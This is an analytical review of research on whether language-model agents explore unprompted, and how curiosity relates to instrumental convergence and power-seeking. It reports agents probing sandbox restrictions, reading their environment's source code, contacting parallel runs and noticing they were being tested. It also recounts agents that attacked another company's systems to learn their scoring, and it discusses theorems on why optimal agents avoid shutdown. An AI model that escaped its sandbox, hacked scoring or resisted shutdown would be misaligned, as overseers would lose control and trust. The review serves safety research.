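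Deleting the technique from Agent 1's files increased the time it needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The deletion also made the agent better at getting many objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

The memory files also preserved mistakes. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never stepped onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the later tests. Agent 7 noted that blocks had to be thrown onto a tower because placing them was unreliable. Erasing this belief made its towers significantly taller. Two of the experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, lower than any built by an inexperienced agent.

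Agent 12's mistake is some evidence against the idea that it sought information. Most of what it didn't know about the island was on the platforms, and one more careful test of jumping could have given it access to them. Models also settle on an option too early in bandit tasks, but that mistake ends with the run, while Agent 12 passed its mistake on to itself every hour.

### The persona and the automatic messages

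The agents' starting files described them as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. They could therefore have been acting out this persona when they explored. To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the description and with a much shorter system prompt. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The persona was therefore probably not necessary for that range. The comparison is coarse, though, because it recorded only which activities from a fixed list each agent had noted in its memory. A persona could change how much time an agent spends on an activity without changing which ones it notes. The search for play episodes did not include these five runs, so there is no count of the four signatures without the persona.

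The agents were still encouraged in other ways. The blank knowledge file came with instructions to label claims as verified facts or hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows such instructions will tend to run experiments. The agents also frequently signalled that they were finished, and each time a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." People in Deci's experiment, by contrast, could put the puzzles aside for the rest of the break. The 30 hours of activity are therefore weak evidence of how long the agents would have continued on their own.

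The persona and the messages were not enough either. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received both, but only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or organising their files. Each model ran inside its developer's coding assistant, which has its own default instructions, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

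The early runs are the most relevant to safety because the agents, which had no task, explored the computer they were running on as well as the island. Before the researchers isolated them, some agents read the island's source code, and some came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Agents also inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers don't say how often this happened.

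### Public-service files and an empty sandbox

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in folders of realistic office files. The four scenarios were a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each contained problems that an agent could notice and work on, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it.

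The researchers tested ten models, most of them small or fairly old, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They used three open-ended prompts (such as "Do what you want.") and a fourth that asked for a summary of the files. This gave 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

Across all runs, agents spent 84.1% of their turns exploring, and about a third of those turns rereading files. In the open-ended runs, 96.9% of agents read the scenario's records, but only 18.7% produced a file or set themselves a task. When asked for a summary, 86.0% produced something, though only half read the records they were supposed to summarise.

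These averages hide large differences between models. Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any open-ended run. Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but much of its output was boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped.

The re-reading is hard to explain as curiosity. First-time readings of the records made up 7.9% of all turns. Even if all of them had occurred in open-ended runs, they would average only about four per run, while each scenario had nine to eleven such files. An agent seeking novelty or information would open the remaining files before returning to old ones. Some of these models may have re-read files because they lost track of what they had read, but that would not be curiosity either.

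An agent that produces nothing has not necessarily failed. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one, so the researchers counted the run as inactive if it did nothing else. An agent may also be right to leave a hospital's staffing records alone when nobody has asked for a change.

For comparison, Kozachek and Srivastava used Kozachek's earlier study, *Do what you want* (2026), which ran the same ten models 1,000 times with the same prompts in a nearly empty sandbox. They recalculated its results to cap runs in both environments at 50 turns.

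| Open-ended runs | Empty sandbox | Public-service files |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Turns spent re-reading, per run | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Turns spent on boundary probing, per run | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Runs in which the agent stated that it needed an instruction | 1.2% | 32.4% |

Giving agents something to work on did not clearly change how often they produced anything, but it reduced boundary probing (testing what the environment's restrictions permit) by about 60%. An explicit task had a similar effect. In the public-service runs, boundary probing took up 0.7% of turns. Most of it was reasoning about software the sandbox had blocked, and agents rarely tried to escape.

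The reduction in probing may occur because an empty sandbox contains little to investigate besides its restrictions. This would fit an agent that explores to learn how its environment works, but also one that is looking for something to do. In either case, a developer who tests an agent only in a folder full of files may underestimate how often it will probe its restrictions in a nearly empty one.

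The reduction may be larger or smaller with other prompts. When the researchers reworded two of the prompts in the empty sandbox without changing their meaning, one model's boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0–0.1. In the city-budget scenario, rewording "Do what you want." raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 0.13 turns per run to 0.6–1.0. The models also differed a lot. In the empty sandbox, Apertus 8B averaged 2.15 probing turns per run and GPT-4.1-mini averaged none.

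### Agents with little except a memory

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents even less to explore. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only briefly. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles. Each cycle after the first started from the agent's last message in the previous one. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

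| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7: all of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 | o3 designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents |
| Experimenting on itself | 4: two of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Gemini predicted its own next action and was wrong |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7: all of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | Opus compared its identity to a jazz improvisation |

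According to the system prompt, agents had no task and could do what they wanted, but each was "designed for continuous exploration" and was to choose what to explore. Only their choice of subject was therefore unprompted. The environment helps explain why so many agents focused on themselves, since it contained little besides their own notes and a person to talk to.

Szeider describes some models as deterministic because all three of their runs followed the same pattern. However, he used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which keep the output's randomness low, so similar runs are unsurprising. Three runs per model are also too few to show that a pattern would hold under a different prompt.

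No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is weak evidence against a general drive for control, because the agents could have asked the operator. They had no tools for acting on anything outside their notes, so the experiment could not show whether they would take more access if it were available.

### Choosing what to do and what to learn

Without a task, an agent still has to choose what to do next, and some models do this badly. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, instructed the small model Qwen3-4B to set its own tasks in a folder that contained its own program. It looked through the files only if the system prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often reread the same ones. Over repeated runs it chose standard programming exercises, including a calculator, a password generator and several programs for recognising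 square numbers. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded completing it. Recording each task with its action and outcome made its choices more varied, which suggests that poor records caused some of the repetition.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, measured such choices more precisely. They compared 175 people with five language models in an alchemy game, and each model played the game 50 times. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. The game told the player only whether the guess was correct. After the last turn, the player took a surprise test on all the potions. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

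If the recipes are treated as unrelated, the first guess at a two-ingredient potion, with 12 possible recipes, had a 1 in 12 chance of being right and an expected information gain of 0.41 bits. The gain was 0.25 bits for a four-ingredient potion, with 24 possible recipes, and zero for a potion whose recipe was already known. An agent that sought information would therefore start with the easy potions, stay with each one until it found the recipe, and then move on.

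People came fairly close to this. They succeeded on only 40% of their turns because they kept attempting potions they had not solved, and they got 64% right on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of potions was the most like people's, and its test scores were nearly perfect.

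Asking the models to reason step by step reduced but did not remove the gap between GPT-5's and Qwen's performance in the game and on the test. GPT-5's first result came from its minimal reasoning setting, so it may underestimate the model's normal performance. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the student participants had little consistent effect.

### Why the results differ

In both the island and public-service experiments, agents looked around when they had no task. The results differ on what the agents did next, partly because the researchers counted different things. Climbing a hill counted as an activity on the island, while reading every record in an office folder and then stopping counted as producing nothing. The 18.7% figure therefore measures how often agents began work of their own, and is a poor measure of how curious they were.

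Behavior without a task also varies by model. On the island, larger Claude models showed more signs of play than smaller ones. Kozachek and Srivastava found a similar contrast when they gave models a vague instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of runs, while no other model exceeded 20%. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote files that contradicted the records in 35% of runs.

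General ability alone cannot explain how much an agent does without a task, because GPT-5.5 did little on the island while the older GPT-5 completed projects in all three of Szeider's runs. Unlike the agents on the island, Szeider's had no simulated body to control, so they could carry out their projects entirely in writing. GPT-5.5 also spent much of its time on the island working on its files, so it may have been more active than its lack of towers suggests.

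The agents also had very different amounts of time. Public-service runs averaged about 140 seconds, compared with 30 hours on the island, where one agent first reached the Spire in its last hour. But more time would probably not have helped the agents that spent 50 turns repeating themselves.

Finally, agents could learn more by acting on the island. An agent learns nothing by rereading a file, but one that has learned to throw a block can still try jumping before it throws. The office files allowed fewer such experiments, and changing them could have affected residents or patients if the scenario had been real. An agent could therefore reasonably be more cautious in the office than on the island.

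### Applying the tests for a drive

The four tests are whether exploration continues when it is useless, when it has a downside and when the prompt is neutral, and whether it fades once nothing is left to learn.

Removing the task makes exploration less useful, but an agent can still expect to use what it learns. The island agents read in their knowledge file that it was meant to guide future behaviour. An agent that receives the message "continue doing whatever you want to do" may also conclude that someone wants to see it do something. Its exploration would then be instrumental, even though no one had given it a goal. The alchemy game is a better test in this respect because the players did not know that an exam was coming, but a game about discovering recipes still suggests to any player that the goal is to discover them.

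None of these experiments required agents to give up a valued resource in order to explore. The alchemy game came closest, since trying an unsolved potion usually meant failing when a known recipe would have guaranteed success. GPT-5 and Qwen mostly used known recipes, which is evidence against a strong drive for information in those models at the settings used. Gemini tried unsolved potions as well as known ones, but it solved them quickly enough that its overall success rate was higher than people's, so it gave up little by exploring.

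Opus 4.7 did best when the prompt changed, keeping its range of activities without the curious persona, while Qwen3-4B explored only when encouraged. In the public-service scenarios, researchers tested two models with reworded prompts. Both kept their general style, but the share of Llama's runs that produced something varied from 30% to 100%. A single prompt is therefore not enough to measure how strong a tendency is.

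The evidence on fading is mixed. Re-reading unchanged files is the opposite of what a drive for information predicts. Agent 12's drawings are harder to classify. Each figure was new, as a drive for novelty would require, but arranging the same cubes into an anchor and later a sailboat taught the agent little about the island. Such figures, like the pictures on a noisy television, offer almost endless novelty but little to learn.

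The island agents became less active after a few hours in a single session. The length of the session is a more likely cause than satisfied curiosity, because starting a new session every hour made them active again, even though they still had their notes on everything they had learned.

The island agents may also have had a drive for control. They looked for ways to climb higher, throw further and make more cubes, all of which gave them more options. But these are also the most obvious things to do with hills and blocks. Cloos and colleagues did not test whether an agent would give up an activity it preferred in order to have more options later.

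Opus 4.7 on the island is therefore the strongest candidate for a curiosity-like drive, but it has passed only the test with a changed prompt, and only in five runs. The next experiment would also remove the knowledge file's instructions and the automatic messages, and let the agent end its session at any time. If it still explored, researchers could offer it another use for its remaining steps and measure how many it still spent exploring.

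## Where a tendency to explore could come from

If Claude Opus 4.7 has a stable tendency to explore, something in its training produced it. The model may have learned to imitate curious people, or its developer may have given it a curious character. It may also have learned that exploring helps it complete tasks, or received an explicit reward for novelty. Several of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they predict different behaviour.

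### Imitating curious people

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Some of this text describes people exploring, such as a programmer's account of hunting for a bug or a player's notes on what happens at the edge of a game's map. To predict such text well, the model has to learn what a curious person would do next. When an agent's session resembles this kind of text, opening an unfamiliar folder may be the most likely continuation.

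The activities on the island fit this explanation. Agent 9 laid out Orion and Cassiopeia in cubes, and after throwing the ring into the sea it built a heart in memory of the ring. Although the simulator has no air, one agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, which would be a sensible guess about a real ring.

Cloos and colleagues argue that their agents could not have just replayed memorised examples, because the island was new to them and what they learned there improved their later results. This rules out copying, but the agents could still be imitating the way people test guesses. A model that has read thousands of accounts of people doing this can test a guess about blocks it has never seen. Szeider suspects that his agents' habits reflect their training data, but did not test this.

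If models learn the tendency by imitating human writing, a model that has had only pretraining should already have it. The tendency should also depend on whose writing the session resembles. An agent should explore more when its session reads like a laboratory notebook than when it reads like a clerk's filing log, even if neither session contains instructions about exploring.

### Training a curious character

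After pretraining, developers train the model to respond as a particular character. They can write down the traits they want, have the model produce several answers to each prompt, and train it towards the answers that best fit the description. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists curiosity among the traits the company hopes the model will have. A model trained this way could act curious even when its prompt doesn't mention curiosity. A habit of asking about a user's work might extend to looking around the user's files.

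*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-reported curiosity with their behavior. Nine models completed a psychological questionnaire, rating each of its 24 items from 1 to 7. The table shows average scores on two of the questionnaire's six scales for some of the models. Joyous exploration is enthusiasm for new experiences and knowledge, and thrill seeking is willingness to take risks for new experiences.

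| | Joyous exploration | Thrill seeking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 4.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.60 | 4.18 |

The researchers then adapted three behavioural experiments. In the first, models guessed words with missing letters and could ask to see the answers. In the second, they chose between a submarine window with a known fish behind it and one with a random fish. In the third, they chatted with a simulated stranger for ten rounds while the researchers counted their questions. Consistent with their questionnaire answers, models generally showed more curiosity about the words and the stranger than about the random fish, while people scored highest on the fish.

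Imitation alone would probably produce a more human profile. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' caution to safety training, which is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after it. The word game is also weak evidence of a drive, because the models gave up nothing to see the answer, and a careful assistant might look just to check its work.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable, intrinsic trait of curiosity, partly because the models answer inconsistently. On a measure of how well answers about the same trait agree, people scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on the six scales, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored a perfect 1.00 for joyous exploration, but only because it gave the maximum answer every time.

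Another reason is that Qwen2.5-7B's scores shifted substantially when the researchers told it to be a curious student or a person without emotions. A prompt can therefore override the model's default character, but training may still have produced that default. The researchers also estimated what answer the model would give at each of its layers, and found that the curiosity score rose only in the last four. They take this as a sign that curiosity does not drive the whole computation. However, a model may settle on any number from 1 to 7 late in its computation, so they would need the same measurement on unrelated questions to interpret this result.

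The study also shows that training can give a model a curious style. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite examples of reasoning to include questions such as "What if" and "Why", then trained models on them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of finding hidden clues rose from 40.3% to 64.0%, compared with 54.5% after training on plain reasoning. Its reasoning was also about a quarter longer, which may account for part of the difference.

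If character training is the source, exploration should increase during that stage. Two copies of the same pretrained model, trained to have different characters, should also explore different amounts under the same neutral prompt. The contrast between Claude and GPT-5.5 on the island does not test this, because those models differ in many other ways.

### Exploring because it pays later

An agent can also learn to explore when it is rewarded only for completing tasks. Suppose an agent has two attempts to repair an unfamiliar program. It can patch the most suspicious file immediately, which works 30% of the time. Or it can spend the first attempt reading the project and taking notes, which leaves no time for a patch but gives the second attempt a 90% chance of success. Success earns 1 point on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second, and the session ends as soon as the agent succeeds.

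An agent that patches at once can expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.43 points, if a second patch is no more likely to work than the first. An agent that reads first can expect 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54 points. In circumstances like these, training will therefore favour reading, even though nobody rewards reading itself.

| Circumstances | Patch at once | Read first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first attempt counts | 0.30 | 0 |
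| Both attempts count and the agent keeps its notes | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| The agent loses its notes between attempts | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The second attempt is on an unrelated program | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on this principle. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. The reward for each action included rewards from later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The researchers compared this method with the best of several ordinary ones, which treat each attempt separately. The tasks included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated web shop.

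| Task | Training | Success within one attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Linked attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Linked attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Web shop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Web shop | Linked attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

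In Minesweeper and the web shop, linked training led to lower success than ordinary training on the first attempt but higher success by the third. The model may have learned to give up some early success for information. The weaker start could also be due to less practice, since the linked method trained on only eight first attempts per task and the ordinary method trained on 24. Linked training also helped with kinds of household tasks the model had not trained on. For example, success on cooling an object and putting it away was 81.0% after linked training and 58.1% after ordinary training.

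Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested when such exploration appears. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on records of random play to predict the reward of each arm in three-armed bandits, then had it always choose the arm with the highest predicted reward. Each bandit stayed the same for a random number of rounds before a new one replaced it. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1, the agent scored 0.70 when bandits lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted three and 0.04 when they lasted one. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced the 30-round score to −0.05.

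Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory, but their scores measure whether exploring helped the agent rather than how much it explored. If every bandit lasts one round, even an agent that explores constantly scores about zero because it can never use what it learns. The results show when exploration is useful, and it is reasonable to expect training to encourage it under those conditions.

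Looking ahead mattered less than the researchers expected. The agent did about as well on the bandits when they trained it to consider only the current round. They suggest that its predictions varied somewhat randomly when it had little evidence, so it sometimes tried a lever it knew little about. Looking ahead did help in a grid where the agent had to find a goal, raising its score from 0.41 to 0.67.

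Training on total reward can also fail to produce exploration. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that agents get stuck without exploring when exploration means giving up early reward. In the repair example, an agent that has not yet learned to use its notes gains only 0.18 points by reading first, so training may discourage reading before the agent learns to benefit from it. Pretraining can help, because a model that has read about people using notes may use them from the start.

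Selecting agents for task success can also indirectly select for curiosity. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system by Alet and colleagues that trains agents with various curiosity bonuses in an inner loop and searches for better bonuses in an outer loop. If the outer loop keeps the bonuses that lead to the most task success, the resulting agents still seek novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given animals curiosity in a similar way. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one that completes the most tasks could select for curiosity without intending to.

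If an agent explores because of task reward and has learned when exploration increases that reward, it should explore less on its last attempt or when it knows its notes will disappear. If it has learned only a habit, it may keep exploring in those cases. The habit should be strongest for the kinds of exploration that training rewarded, so a coding agent might open every folder but not ask a stranger any questions.

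### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Developers can also reward novelty directly while training a language model. Many models learn mathematics by writing several answers to each problem. A program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) add a curiosity bonus to this process. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (*CDE*), has two versions.

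The first version rewards answers that the model itself considers unlikely. For an answer with *T* tokens, the bonus is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question and *o*ₜ is the token at position *t*. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. The total reward is

*r*′ = *r* + ω min(|*r*|/κ, α*B*)

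where *r* is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of *r*, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω and α set to 1 and κ to 2. If an answer's tokens typically have a probability of 82%, its bonus is 0.2. If they typically have a probability of 41%, the bonus is 0.9, which the limit cuts to 0.5. With the bonus added, the reward for a correct answer is 1.2 if the answer is familiar and 1.5 if it is unfamiliar. The reward for a wrong answer is −0.8 if the model was confident in it and −0.5 if the answer is unfamiliar. Training therefore favours unusual solutions that work, and discourages confident mistakes most.

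*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can inflate this kind of novelty score by writing incoherent text. The limit reduces this danger because no wrong answer in the example can earn as much as a correct one. But an oddly worded correct answer still earns more than a clear one.

The second version uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads and train each on a different random sample of answers. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.25, while four estimates of 0.45 give zero. The heads tend to agree about answers similar to those they have been trained on often, so the bonus works much like a visit count. Dai and colleagues prove that the two correspond in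 a simplified setting, and found that disagreement fell steadily during training.

They tested both versions with Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%, and a critic with 16 heads raised it from 46.5% to 48.6%. On the AIME, a difficult competition with 30 problems a year, accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points, or less than one extra problem. The perplexity bonus helped only when its weight fell over time; with a constant weight, average accuracy stayed at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then cut it abruptly.

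Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, instead measure novelty by random network distillation. Their method, i-MENTOR, scores only complete answers, because scoring every partial answer would be slow and would overrepresent short texts, which occur at the start of every answer. i-MENTOR gives the novelty bonus only to wrong answers, so that the model tries new approaches to problems it cannot yet solve. It adds the bonus after comparing the answers' ordinary rewards, so a correct answer never loses credit for being familiar.

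i-MENTOR raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4% on puzzles that require combining four numbers to make a target number, and from 80.8% to 82.5% on easier school mathematics. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% relative improvement on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 30% to 36.7%, the equivalent of two more problems out of 30.

These experiments show that curiosity bonuses can improve training, but not that they leave a model curious. Both methods reward unusual answers to mathematics problems, and neither study tested whether the trained model explores an environment when it has no task. If the perplexity bonus did give a model a lasting drive, the model might write stranger text rather than open more folders. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they receive the bonus, then comparing what they do in the open-ended condition.

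### Why reinforcement learning often narrows behaviour

Both groups introduced their bonuses because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat what already works. In the extreme form, called entropy collapse, the model's entropy (its average uncertainty in choosing the next token) falls to a very low level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how this can happen during training, leaving the model with few alternatives to try. The main cause is that training keeps making the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely. The diversity of the training data also affects how far entropy falls.

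In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Cui and colleagues found a formula for the relationship, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports as

*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*

where *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, but when entropy reaches zero it stops at *b* − *a*. The model has then used up the variety that it was trading for better results.

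*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that when a model's entropy falls, the model may be losing mistakes or redundant wording as well as useful strategies. *BODHI* (2026) separated some of these possibilities in mazes by preventing models from making illegal moves. Performance rose about threefold for a model trained by reinforcement learning and about eightfold for one trained to imitate another model's answers. The imitation-trained model had started behind but then did about 60% better than the other. Reinforcement learning had therefore reduced the variety of legal routes as well as the number of illegal moves.

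This counts against the idea that task reward generally makes models curious. Ye and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-4B explored less of its environment after training on tasks alone. Jiang and colleagues trained with linked attempts, which preserved more variety than ordinary training but less than the original model had.

An agent with very low entropy can still explore thoroughly. For example, an agent that always reads every file before it starts work has no variety in its behaviour, but it investigates each new project completely. Entropy collapse makes an agent less likely to explore by chance or to find new strategies during training, but it does not remove a habit of exploring that training has rewarded.

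### Testing the explanations during training

The evidence that exploration arises unprompted is strongest in cases where "unprompted" means only that nobody assigned a task. There is weaker evidence that agents explore without encouragement, because Szeider's prompt and the automatic messages on the island both encouraged them to keep going. No experiment has shown that curiosity arises without training that taught or rewarded it, and character training and task reward are both plausible sources.

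A developer could learn much more by testing saved copies of one model from before and after each stage of training. The developer would put each copy in the same unfamiliar environment with a neutral prompt, no task and the freedom to stop. A model fresh from pretraining may not use tools reliably, so every copy would first need the same brief practice on tool-use examples that involve no exploration. Exploration in the earliest copy would point to imitation, while a sharp increase after a later stage would point to that stage.

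The training stages may also work together, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it occasionally. To separate their effects, researchers could train four copies of one pretrained model, giving two a curious character and two a neutral one. Within each pair, one copy would be rewarded for separate attempts and the other for linked attempts. Removing accounts of exploration from the pretraining text of a fifth model would test imitation directly, but would require repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, although a negative result might not apply to larger ones.

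## Curiosity and instrumental convergence

An agent's tendency to explore, whatever its source, is far more dangerous if it leads the agent to seek resources, access or continued operation. Many researchers expect capable agents to seek these things anyway because they help with almost any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Information may also help with almost any goal, so agents without curiosity would still look for it. A curious agent, which values learning for its own sake, may need resources, access and continued operation to keep learning. It might also go on exploring after its task is done, when an agent that explores only to complete the task should stop.

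### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the idea with a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. The robot cannot win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors.

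Omohundro adds an "exploration drive", because the robot benefits from searching for new resources, especially if it gets to them before anyone else. The robot would also seek information, perhaps by trading, spying, breaking into computers or building better sensors. None of this requires curiosity. The exploration is instrumental, because the robot would stop searching if nothing it could find would help it win.

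Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would help them achieve many different final goals in many situations. These include self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but few people feel driven to do it. An agent will often value information as it values better reasoning, because both improve its decisions.

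### Information as a means to other goals

The argument that agents without curiosity will seek information, and then power, has five premises. Each is open to an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| An agent is usually unsure which action would serve its goal best. | An agent with a narrow goal or a reliable adviser may have little left to find out. |
| Information helps it choose better, whatever its goal. | Information takes time and effort to gather, and much of it would not change any decision. |
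| A capable agent will therefore pursue information. | The agent may have other values, such as respect for privacy, that outweigh the benefit. |
| Gathering information takes access, resources and continued operation, so the agent will pursue these too. | It may need only modest amounts, which its user may already have provided. |
| It will do so even when people object. | This follows only if their objections count for little in its decisions. |

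The claim that information helps has the most support. In standard models the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Bostrom points out that these models make assumptions that often fail in practice, for example that other agents cannot tell what the agent knows. The models also leave out the resources needed to gather and store information. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests the part of its brain it no longer needs. Similarly, the invoice agent should leave "old_trials" closed if looking inside takes more steps than it saves.

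Agents can still go to great lengths to get information that matters to them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how they were scored. This is instrumental exploration because the knowledge was a means to a passing score.

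### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim that agents will protect their access to future options. In their model, the environment has a finite number of states and actions, the agent always knows which state it is in, and each state carries a fixed reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

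Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in that state and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the best policy can collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's present position, which it can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average per step.

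Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 0.5, the average reward. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 0.67, because it can choose the better one. With four such states, its power is 0.8.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For them, only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time they end up spending in each state. The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns and has two conditions:

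- The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- The patterns in the two sets must share no states with any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

Suppose the rewards of any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way. Under the two conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is what "tend to" means in the paper's title.

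The model represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four rooms or accept shutdown. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to these five states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 24 of them. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in 80% of cases.

Turner and colleagues expect similar results for agents that are not quite optimal or cannot see everything, but have not proved them. Their theorem describes where an optimal agent ends up but not how it gets there. The paper's most alarming statement, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture.

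The theorem does not directly cover curiosity, because it assumes that a state's reward never changes, whereas count bonuses and information gain depend on the agent's history. Including the whole history in the state would solve this problem, but the number of states would then be infinite over unlimited time.

### What the thesis can predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step and instead assumes they care only about final outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about their goals treats every outcome as equally likely to be the one they want most. An agent has more power if it can give these outcomes a wider range of probabilities.

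If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Staying in operation usually has this advantage over being destroyed, because a surviving agent could get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also has this advantage, since the agent can act as if it had never received it. Tarsney therefore finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, including its claim about information.

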